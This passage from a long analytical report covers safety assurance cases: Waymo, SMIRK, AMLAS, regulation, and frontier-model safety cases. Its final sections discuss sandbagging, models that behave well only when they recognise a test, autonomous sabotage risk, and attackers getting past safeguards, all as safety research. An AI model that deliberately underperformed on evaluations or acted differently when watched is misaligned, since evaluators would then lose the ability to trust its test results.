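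In both the Uber and the Epic cases, the weakest claim was about people. Uber assumed that its operator would notice anything the software missed. Epic's customers expected the software to find problems that their doctors had overlooked. Testing the model alone could not have supported either assumption.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to its own paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company formally reviews whether its cars are ready before it deploys them in new environments or operating conditions, and then monitors whether they meet the measures on which it based its approval.

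Waymo has since organised this work as a safety case. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the approach in three words:

- Layered: engineers define hazards and acceptance criteria separately for different layers, such as the car's hardware, its driving behaviour and the running of the service.
- Credible: a separate assessment examines whether the claims, arguments and evidence deserve belief.
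- Dynamic: before release, safety is a prediction that the company judges acceptable. After release, experience should steadily increase confidence in it.

On paper, Waymo's published method answers most of the questions that a model card leaves open. But Waymo sets the acceptance criteria and decides whether it has met them. It has published the method but not the full case with its evidence, so outsiders can check the result more easily than the reasoning.

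Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

Chance is unlikely to explain a reduction measured over that much driving. At the 2013 national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have injured about 208 people over the same distance. An 82% cut would leave about 37, and random variation could plausibly put the count between 26 and 51. Even 51 would be a 75% reduction. (These counts are illustrative. Waymo compares its actual counts with human crash rates in similar conditions.) Waymo's own choice of human drivers for the comparison is a bigger source of uncertainty, but an error there would have to be very large to remove the whole advantage.

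The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate, 270 million miles of human driving would have led to about three deaths, which is too few for a useful comparison. Kalra and Paddock's mileage calculation predicted this problem.

The record also covers many versions of the software. If Waymo's changes have mostly been improvements, the average understates how safe the current version is. But one bad update could make the next version less safe while barely changing an average over 270 million miles.

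The safety case should not get all the credit for the 82 percentage points, because Waymo also differed from Uber in 2018 in experience, sensors, budget and software maturity. A company that can afford a careful safety case can also hire good engineers. The comparison does show that a company can write a safety case and still release its product.

### The freeway pause

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

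The crash record could not have ruled out a problem on freeways, because an average over all roads can hide one. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of that year, so most of the 270 million miles must come from other roads. Suppose human drivers would have had 5% of their injury crashes on freeways. If Waymo's cars had 87% fewer injury crashes than humans in cities and 13% more on freeways, the overall reduction would still be 82% (0.95 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 1.13 = 0.18). This breakdown is invented, and Waymo's freeway driving may be excellent apart from the closures.

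Injury counts also leave out events like these. A car that drives into a closed section of freeway is in a hazardous state even if the workers there have time to move. A safety performance indicator could detect this even when no one is hurt, by checking a claim such as "the car recognises a closed road and stays out of it".

Stopping the freeway service while keeping the city service is what a well-scoped safety case should lead to, because the new evidence undermined one claim about one part of the operational domain. However, California acted first, and Waymo's readiness reviews had approved freeway driving. A second pause in one year suggests that either the reviews or the repairs after the first pause missed something important.

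### What current rules require

Regulators differ in when they get involved as well as in what they require. The National Academies committee notes that the Federal Aviation Administration generally works with developers from early in a project, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end. The aviation regulator can therefore object to a design before the manufacturer has built it, whereas the road regulator often has to order a recall.

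The rules fall on a range from a required argument to a required set of documents.

| Rule or standard | Status | What developers must produce | Explicit safety argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Concept paper from 2024, not a binding rule | Evidence that they met a list of objectives for data, training and testing | No |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | Voluntary standard | A safety case that they keep up to date | Yes |
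| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Safety requirements linked to data, with an assurance argument | Yes |
| UN regulation on driverless vehicles | Adopted in June 2026 | A safety case and reports from service | Yes |
| FDA review of medical devices | Binding, if the software counts as a device | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, often by comparison with a device already on sale | In part |
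| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law with delayed start dates | A risk management process, technical documents, logs and monitoring | No |

UL 4600 comes closest to the definition of an assurance case. As the National Academies committee describes it, each safety claim needs evidence and logical reasoning, and the case covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. ISO/PAS 8800 applies the same idea to the parts of a car that use machine learning. Neither standard is law, so no inspector will stop a sale just because the manufacturer ignored them, though the manufacturer may then have trouble defending itself in court after an accident.

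Aviation guidance for learned components follows the tradition of DO-178C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's paper replaces the objectives that don't suit a neural network, such as tracing each line of code to a requirement, with new ones for data and training. This is sensible, but the new objectives have no service record yet.

### Medical devices

A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States first has to work out whether the FDA regulates it. Congress exempted software that supports a clinician's decision if it meets four criteria. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria. Its commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington points out that many existing policies remain and doesn't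 consider the revision a fundamental shift.

Sepsis alerts show how hard it is to tell which software the FDA treats as a device. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* explains that the FDA no longer counts time-critical use as a reason for failing the third. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, still lists time-critical sepsis alerts as devices. The two accounts are compatible, because a sepsis alert could fail another criterion. A hospital that reads only the first account might still conclude that its alert needs no review.

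The exemption is based on the idea that a clinician stays in charge. The National Academies committee observes that with medical AI, a human commonly remains responsible for the patient, and that this is at odds with most safety-critical engineering, where a system is expected to be safe without human intervention. The sepsis model shows the difficulty of relying on a clinician, because a doctor can check an alert but has nothing to check when the model fails to flag a sick patient.

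FDA authorisation doesn't guarantee much public evidence either. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43%). Some of those manufacturers may have given the FDA data that they never published, but hospitals can't check that data. The Epic model shows why they might want to, since the developer's figure was accurate for one definition of sepsis but misleading for the decision that hospitals had to make.

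### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices. (General-purpose models have separate rules.) The developer of a high-risk system must:

- identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, throughout the system's life;
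- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible;
- write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- achieve suitable accuracy and robustness;
- monitor the system after sale.

This list covers nearly everything that goes into an assurance case. The Act requires a judgment about acceptable risk, which model cards lack. But it doesn't require the developer to set out the reasoning that connects the test results to that judgment, so a company could file extensive documentation without explaining why the evidence is enough. For most of the listed uses, the developer also does the assessment itself.

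The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their existing regulators, who are supposed to take its requirements into account when they update their own rules. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### Whether missing requirements explain the neglect

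One explanation for the lack of assurance is that most software companies have never had to provide it. A company that sells a photo app or a recommendation system can release it, watch for complaints and fix what breaks. Developers who learned to work this way would naturally do the same when building systems for hospitals and roads.

The cases fit this explanation fairly well. Epic and Uber both did roughly what their regulators required, which was very little. Uber appointed a head of safety after a death. Buyers did not make up for the weak requirements with their own checks. Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally, and more than half of American hospitals and health systems already use Epic's software, so switching on its model was presumably the easy choice.

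Waymo is the main exception. No federal rule required it to write a safety case, so fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or a lost permit can apparently be enough for some companies. Those pressures are strongest when everyone can see who caused the harm, as when a driverless car hits someone and the crash makes the news within hours. Requirements therefore seem most needed where failures are hard to see. When a sepsis model misses a patient whom the doctors also missed, the death looks like any other death from sepsis, and it took outside researchers with access to hospital records to discover how often this happened.

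The strongest argument against early requirements is that people can die because of the delay. By the rough calculation above, Waymo's cars kept about 170 people from being injured over 270 million miles. If a regulator had required 275 million miles without a death before allowing the first paying passenger, Waymo would still be testing. Any workable rule for such systems has to let developers start with a safety argument based on engineering, simulation and limited trials, and then expand the service as evidence comes in.

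This argument hardly applies to the sepsis model. Existing records were enough to check its predictions against the time of treatment, and a delay of some months would have done patients little harm because the first version gave almost no early warning. The burden of a requirement depends on how long the missing evidence takes to collect, which for many medical and administrative models is weeks or months.

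The National Academies committee notes that most safety standards require new tests and recertification when a manufacturer changes a system. If every retraining led to a full review, a company might leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. The FDA partly solves this problem by letting developers get approval in advance for a specific plan of future changes.

The other objection is that companies will produce documents instead of safety. Uber's history supports this. It had written rules against phone use and a drug-testing policy, but it applied them so loosely that nobody tested the operator for drugs even after the crash. NHTSA's guidance listed 12 safety elements for companies to address in a self-assessment but included no way to judge the answers. The NTSB recommended that these reports be compulsory and, separately, that NHTSA evaluate them, without which the requirement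 would mostly produce more reports.

Evaluation requires skilled people, and regulators compete for them with the companies they oversee. The National Academies committee suggests an independent body for each field that would collect reports of crashes and near misses, analyse their causes and publish the results, much as aviation does. Under this scheme, Waymo would have to report a car that drove onto a closed freeway and hurt nobody, and other companies could check whether their own cars would do the same.

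## Attempts to write assurance cases for machine learning

Several newer standards call for a safety argument that covers learned components, so it matters whether anyone can write a good one. Companies rarely publish theirs. Diemert and colleagues note that real assurance cases often contain trade secrets and details of remaining risks. So most of what outsiders know comes from published methods, research demonstrations and prototype tools.

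### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the method from the University of York, is the most fully described of these attempts. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using a stop-sign detector as an example. They designed AMLAS for models that finish learning from labelled examples before release, not for large language models.

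At each stage, safety engineers work alongside the developers, keep the resulting documents and measurements, and use them to complete an argument template. Together, the completed arguments form the component's safety case.

| Stage | What the engineers do | Evidence they produce | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role | The component meets its share of the safety requirements in the stated conditions |
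| 2. Safety requirements | Turn that share into measurable limits on performance and robustness | Expert reviews or simulations of the limits | The limits capture what the system needs |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect and check three separate datasets | A justification of the data requirements, a collection log and the results of the checks | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
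| 4. Model learning | Train candidate models and choose one | A log of design decisions and internal test results | The development approach is sound, and the model meets the limits on internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data its developers never used, and prove properties where possible | Test results, proofs and a justification of the test data | The model meets the limits on new inputs |
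| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test it in place and plan how to monitor it | A log of assumptions, integration test results and a check of the hardware | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system |

The pedestrian detector can go through the same stages. In the example below, the limit of 7% missed pedestrians comes from SMIRK, the simulated braking system, and the test results are invented.

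In the scoping stage, the engineers record that the car uses country roads, that its radar reports objects ahead and that a driver can still brake. They require the detector to find people early enough for the car to stop. This requirement doesn't mention machine learning and would be the same for a human lookout. AMLAS assumes that somebody has already identified the right hazards for the whole car. If they missed one, the remaining five stages are unlikely to reveal it.

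At stage two, the engineers make the requirement measurable. At night, the detector must miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The engineers also have to justify the 7% limit. They could simulate a car whose detector misses 7% of pedestrians and count the collisions. If there are more collisions than the tolerable risk allows, the limit is too high, and meeting it does not show that the detector is safe enough.

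Paterson and colleagues' example is weaker here. They start with three sensible requirements for stop signs: detect them in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report nonexistent signs in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace all three with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Two detectors can get the same score with different rates of misses and false alarms. Paterson and colleagues do require engineers to show that the score guarantees the original three requirements, but it seems easier to keep the three limits separate, as SMIRK's developers did.

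For stage three, suppose the team collects pictures of 600 randomly chosen pedestrians at night and keeps them away from the developers. A second team checks the labels. The data claim fails if, for example, some of the 600 were photographed on streets that also appear in the training data. Coverage is harder to establish. In the stop-sign example, the engineers list six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. They ask for examples of every viable combination, of which there are up to 1,728.

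Stage four usually produces several models that meet the limits. One might miss 3% of people and another 5%, but the first might brake more often when nothing is there. The developers have to choose between them and record why. If the log gives only "best score" as the reason, a reviewer has reason to doubt the choice.

At stage five the team runs the chosen model on the 600 pedestrians. If it misses 31 or fewer, its miss rate is below 7% with 95% confidence, provided that the misses are independent. If it misses 40, the measured rate is 6.7%, which is too close to 7% to establish the claim with that confidence. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be challenging and to over-represent difficult cases. Such data is good for finding faults, but a confidence bound needs a random sample, so the team should report results on the difficult pictures separately. The team may also be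 able to prove how much simulated fog the model can tolerate on each test picture before its answer changes.

The car's computer is smaller than the one the developers used, so at stage six they compress the model by storing its parameters less precisely. They then repeat the test on the car's hardware. Suppose the original model missed 28 of the 600 people and the compressed one misses 37. The claim that held at stage five no longer holds, although nobody retrained the model.

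Monitoring also starts at this stage, and engineers may have to return to the beginning because of what it reveals. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, deployment revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis: the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

### What the SMIRK team found

Other researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to the AI Clinician, which recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. Scoping and setting requirements were the hardest stages for the AI Clinician, because doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment.

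SMIRK, a braking system, is the most useful demonstration for an outsider because Borg and colleagues published the software, the data and the complete safety case for its learned component. In a two-year project, they produced all 34 documents and other items of evidence that AMLAS prescribes. The system needed a large safety case even though it was designed only for simulated country roads in good conditions.

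The detector alone raised too many false alarms to meet one of its requirements, so it needed a "safety cage", a second neural network that tries to reconstruct each picture of a supposed pedestrian. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unlike the pedestrians in the training data, and SMIRK then ignores the object. The table gives the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
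|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The cage cut false alarms to well below the limit, but it also rejected real people. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row makes this doubtful. They wrote the requirement as 99% of sequences, which allows 1% to fail, but compared the result with a limit of 3%. SMIRK's result of 2.3% is within the 3% limit but above 1%. One of the two numbers may be a slip, and whether SMIRK met the requirement depends on which one is wrong.

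The results by group raise another doubt. The cage caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were in pictures of men. Men appear in a third of the verification pictures. If they also appear in a third of the nearby ones, SMIRK misses about 8% of nearby men, over the 7% limit. The limit covers pedestrians as a whole, so SMIRK doesn't breach it as written. But Borg and colleagues singled out children as the most troublesome group, showed that SMIRK met the limits for them, and did not do the same for men.

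Neither problem shows that SMIRK would have hit anyone. In all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, it began braking at the first opportunity, and it avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. It never braked for cones or other non-pedestrian objects. Readers can find both problems with simple arithmetic because the team published everything, which is a good argument for open safety cases.

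Borg and colleagues also describe what they found difficult:

- Nothing appears in a simulator unless someone adds it. The detector therefore practised on very few things that are not pedestrians, and the team doesn't know how to specify such examples for simulated data.
- Team members struggled with the test measures. If the detector finds a person but draws the box around them badly, the software counts a false alarm, which confused people who thought that a detected pedestrian could never be one.
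- The safety cage worked poorly at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.
- Industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. To keep the project going, the team mostly removed the record of which partner had contributed what.

The last difficulty is probably the hardest to solve with a better method, because an assurance case should make clear who vouches for each claim, and the partners' lawyers wanted to avoid that.

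### Tools for developers

A safety case is easier to keep accurate if developers produce the evidence as part of their normal work. Jöckel and colleagues built their notebook tool, pyAC, on this idea. It divides the work into three kinds of element:

- A claim is a statement such as "the team has dealt with wrong labels in the test data".
- A measure is a general way to support the claim, such as finding the wrong labels and correcting them.
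- A blueprint is a notebook with step-by-step instructions and code for carrying out the measure.

A data scientist runs the blueprint on a dataset and writes a conclusion about what the result contributes to the claim. An assessor can later rerun the code in the same notebook. Safety engineers can keep the argument for the whole system in their own software and import the results. Jöckel and colleagues demonstrated pyAC only on the traffic sign labels and did not report a trial with data scientists, so it is unclear whether the tool saves time or leads to better arguments.

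*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which automates more of the process by attaching a small machine-readable record to every dataset and model. The record names a safety property, describes it in words, and gives the measure, the result, the test conditions and a link to the evidence. It also contains a digital fingerprint of the file. If someone retrains the model, the fingerprint no longer matches, so software can detect that the old result belongs to a different model.

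The pedestrian detector's record might show that it missed 28 of 600 people at night. The release software could then block the installation of any model that has no such record or has more than 31 misses.

Zhao also defines rules for combining records. In the paper's example, a chatbot uses 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate to answer questions, and its developers add 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate. The software calculates that the combined set is 92% accurate. After release, a monitor finds that the chatbot's rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. This exceeds the 4% limit, so the system automatically restores the previous version.

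The arithmetic is correct, but the average depends on which questions users ask. If 60% of their questions concern the new documents, the relevant accuracy is 86%. Another of Zhao's rules can overstate robustness. When two models vote, the framework can give the pair the lower of their two robustness scores, which Zhao calls conservative. With scores of 80% and 60%, the pair would get 60%. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, it could succeed as little as 40% of the time.

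Zhao evaluated the framework with a prototype and this one chatbot example, and presents it as a proof of concept. The evaluation shows that software can block a release that breaks a stated rule, but somebody still has to justify the rule. For questions that can't be answered with numbers, Zhao suggests requiring a signed expert review before release, which brings back some of the manual work.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

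The best-known failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the fire hazard that a careful analysis should have found.

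In 2011 Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, criticized assurance cases in general because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe. Diemert and colleagues agree that confirmation bias in assurance cases has contributed to severe accidents.

SMIRK may be a mild example. Its developers had a reason to want their result to meet the requirement, and they compared it with the more lenient of two limits. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

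The interviews by Diemert and colleagues give some support to the complaint about paperwork. Only 6 of the 19 practitioners said they had used an assessment of confidence in a case to help decide whether to deploy a system, while 14 said they had used one to communicate with managers, customers or others. Communication is a legitimate purpose, but a safety case can't prevent many accidents if it has no effect on the decision to deploy.

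We do not yet know whether safety cases reduce accidents. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) collected twelve examples of their use from various fields for NASA. Examples can show that engineers are able to write safety cases, but showing a benefit would require comparing industries or projects with and without them. That is difficult because serious accidents are rare and industries that adopt safety cases tend to change other things at the same time. Of the 19 practitioners, 17 said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but they had chosen this kind of work and were judging projects, not accident rates.

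The same objection applies to most other safety activities, since nobody has good accident statistics for hazard workshops or code reviews either. It is more practical to ask whether a safety case works better than the alternatives for a particular kind of system. Aviation's lists of objectives work well for conventional software, but when a new technology has no accepted list, engineers have to explain their reasoning somewhere. This seems a good reason to write a safety case for a learned component, though it is not evidence that doing so saves lives.

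### Recorded doubts and Assurance 2.0

Many assurance engineers accept the criticism about bias and have responded by adding reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters, to the case itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a video of the detector missing a cyclist who is pushing a bicycle. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, such as a test set from the wrong country.

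Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) build an approach around such doubts in *Assurance 2.0*. They say engineers should treat defeaters like hazards, searching for them systematically and recording how they dealt with each one. They also suggest writing a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. Someone on the pedestrian detector's team would have to make the best argument that the car is unsafe, which is close to what Leveson asked for.

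In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby also want the sub-claims to imply the main claim wherever possible. In many safety cases, they only suggest that it is true. Suppose engineers argue that the braking is safe because they have dealt with missed pedestrians and ghost braking. This follows only if there are no other serious hazards, so they have to state that as a separate claim and support it. Early in a project, they can add a placeholder for whatever is still missing, which stays visible until somebody fills it.

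Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend, for evidence e and claim c, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. For example, the claim might be that the detector meets its limit on the roads where people will use the car. Suppose a good detector would pass a test on photographs from other cities 95% of the time. A detector that is bad on the intended roads might still pass 80% of the time, because the photographs are easier. The result is 0.15/1.75, or about 0.09. If the test used the intended roads, and good detectors passed 90% of the time and bad ones 5%, the result would be 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise engineers to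 think in terms of "low" and "high" instead of numbers. The measure is useful because engineers who apply it have to ask whether a bad detector would also have passed.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a claim counts as unsupported until engineers have either refuted each defeater or examined it and accepted it as a residual doubt. Until then, every claim above it also counts as unsupported, up to the top claim, that the system is safe. Under this rule, SMIRK's discrepancy between 1% and 3% would leave the top claim unsupported until someone settled the discrepancy.

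This only works if somebody raises the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against bias, but note that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a structured review of safety cases from several autonomous vehicle developers. The review starts during development, so the developers can still fix the problems it finds. Outside review can also fail. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod project's independent adviser for approving the work without proper checks.

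In a 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby repeat their view that engineers should concentrate on using AI safely, not on making the AI itself safe. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so it might seem to do the opposite. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that engineers must combine AMLAS with methods for the whole system. A company could still easily finish the component's assurance case, which has a clear procedure, and neglect other parts of the system, such as the driver and the brakes.

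### How much evidence is enough

Engineers can calculate how many pedestrians they need to test, but they have no comparable formula for a whole assurance case. One of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees found defeaters (doubts about the case) useful but didn't know when to stop looking for them. Counting defeaters doesn't help much, because a team that raised 30 and resolved 28 has probably examined its system more thoroughly than a team that raised 5 and resolved them all, even though the second team's record looks better. Experts also disagree about whether resolving a doubt should increase confidence or merely restore it.

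An overall probability would be convenient if anyone could calculate it reliably. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from all 12 of the methods they examined, and Rushby (2017) thinks this is because the methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic of the argument. Even a reliable probability would be hard to interpret, a difficulty that ten of Diemert and colleagues' 19 interviewees mentioned. If a method gives a confidence of 0.82, for example, it isn't clear whether that is enough to deploy a system, or whether 0.87 would be.

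Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, combine four checks: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, whether the argument survives challenge, and what risks remain. This is sensible, but two competent reviewers could apply all four and still disagree about whether to release a system. They would at least be disagreeing about a particular residual doubt, which is easier to discuss than a general feeling that the evidence is weak.

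AMLAS has the same gap at a lower level. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, say only that extensions to conventional methods "may go some way" to closing the remaining gaps.

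### What happens when the model changes

Ewen Denney of NASA, who helped develop a tool for writing safety cases, describes a good case as an active document that engineers update as they learn more about hazards (NASA, *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*, 2020). Denney considers it unfair to criticise safety cases as something "you get approved and then forget about". For a learned component, engineers may have to update the case every time the developers retrain the model.

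Suppose the car maker adds photographs of snow to the training data and retrains the pedestrian detector. The hazards and the 7% limit should still hold, as long as the car's use stays the same. The engineers have to check the new data and repeat the work on learning, verification and deployment, because the old results describe a different model. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, a test of the old model has almost no weight as evidence about the new one if it would have come out the same whether the new model is good or bad. To give it more weight, the engineers need a better reason than a similar average score to think the two models behave alike.

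The developers could rerun the test on the 600 pedestrians in minutes, but the more detectors they test, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. A detector that truly misses 7% of people has about a 4% chance of missing 31 or fewer out of 600. If the developers try 20 such detectors and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is more than half. Using the same 600 pictures each time makes the results less independent, but it also lets the developers gradually tune their models to those pictures. A fresh sample for every release avoids the tuning but requires collecting and labelling pictures of 600 more people each time. The developers would also have to count their failed attempts.

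*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for arguments about models that keep changing, and Zhao's framework could identify which results a new model makes obsolete. Engineers can't use either to decide how much a model must change before they should reopen the hazard analysis, which probably depends on what changed. Adding snow pictures may require only new tests, but if the detector starts predicting where people will walk, the braking software can go wrong in a new way. SMIRK's safety case covers one trained model in one simulator, and Paterson and colleagues list continuous assurance throughout a system's life as future work.

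## Safety cases and safety reports for frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. Unlike SMIRK and Waymo's taxis, which each have one job, it is used to write software, answer medical questions and work for hours as an agent on a company's computers. Its developer learns about many of its uses only after release.

### A system without an operational domain

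The developer of a frontier model can't describe the conditions of use in any useful detail, so nobody can add up the risk across scenarios or use the 3/n formula to put an upper bound on the failure rate in service.

Deliberate misuse makes this worse, because people who want a model's help with a crime will try many phrasings and share the ones that work. How often a dangerous input occurs therefore depends on how the model responds to it, whereas pedestrians don't choose their coats based on which ones a detector misses. If safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

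Capabilities also change from one release to the next, so a test that a model failed last year is weak evidence about its successor.

A car maker in this position would narrow the operational domain, but frontier developers mostly narrow the list of harms. They ask whether a model could contribute to a few named kinds of catastrophe, such as an attack with biological weapons, and deal with other harms elsewhere or not at all. This makes the question manageable, but even a well-supported answer would not show that the model is acceptably safe.

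### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

The leading developers' safety frameworks are company policies. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind has a similar Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, such as a certain level of skill at helping with weapons. The company tests new models against the thresholds, and any model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards.

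For each major release, the developer also publishes a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The safety of the general release therefore depends on whether those safeguards work as well as on what the model can do.

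Risk reports, which are newer, assess the danger from all of a company's models together, including those it uses only internally. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) tried out the format and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that later led to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the first full report under its revised policy in February 2026 and another in August.

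These documents contain acceptance criteria, which model cards lack, but the developer sets the criteria and can change them. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its August report uses updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reason to rewrite a threshold, for example if the first version was vague, but a reviewer should ask whether the models would also have met the old one.

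### Four kinds of argument

Two groups proposed in 2024 that developers should write safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the model can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the model can't cause one given the safeguards around it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause great harm but behaves well.
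- Deference: credible AI advisers say that the model is safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful, and each step is harder to support than the last. Testers can measure ability with difficult tasks and test safeguards by trying to get past them. To show that a model is trustworthy, they also have to rule out the possibility that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. Deferring to an adviser first requires a safety case for that adviser.

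Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to rely on inability, because the companies' frameworks already outline the argument that a model is safe because it is below every capability threshold. They warned that this argument would eventually stop working, and that safety cases would be useful in the long run only if researchers developed alternatives.

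### An argument from failed tests

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an inability argument for computer hacking. In brief, the model can't give dangerous help, because it failed stated tests that would have revealed the ability. The full argument has more steps:

1. The top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" without a number because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably enough to compare them with one.
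2. They divide attacks into familiar and novel kinds.
3. For familiar attacks, they describe scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They choose the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.
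4. They replace the scenario with exercises in which the solver has to retrieve hidden data from a practice system. The limit is the performance of someone one level up, a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. Testers run the exercises and find that the model doesn't lift the non-expert to that level.
6. They argue that the failure was genuine. The testers gave the model good tools, tried many prompts and trained it further on similar tasks, and the model wasn't holding back.

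Most of the difficulty is in steps 4 and 6. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence shows why, because it depends on how often a dangerous model would also stay below the limit. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a harmless model stays below it 95% of the time. If the testers worked hard, a dangerous model might stay below it only 10% of the time, and the measure is (0.95 − 0.10)/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.81. If they tried only one prompt, a dangerous model might stay below it 60% of the time, and the measure falls to (0.95 − 0.60)/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 0.23. The score in the system card could be identical in both cases, so a reader needs to know how hard the testers tried.

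Goemans and colleagues list several reasons to doubt their own argument. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. Testing skills separately may not show what the model can do when it combines them. A government's hackers may have private data on software weaknesses and could train the model to a level of ability the testers never saw. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Training it on correct solutions should bring out a hidden ability, but may not if the solutions are poor examples.

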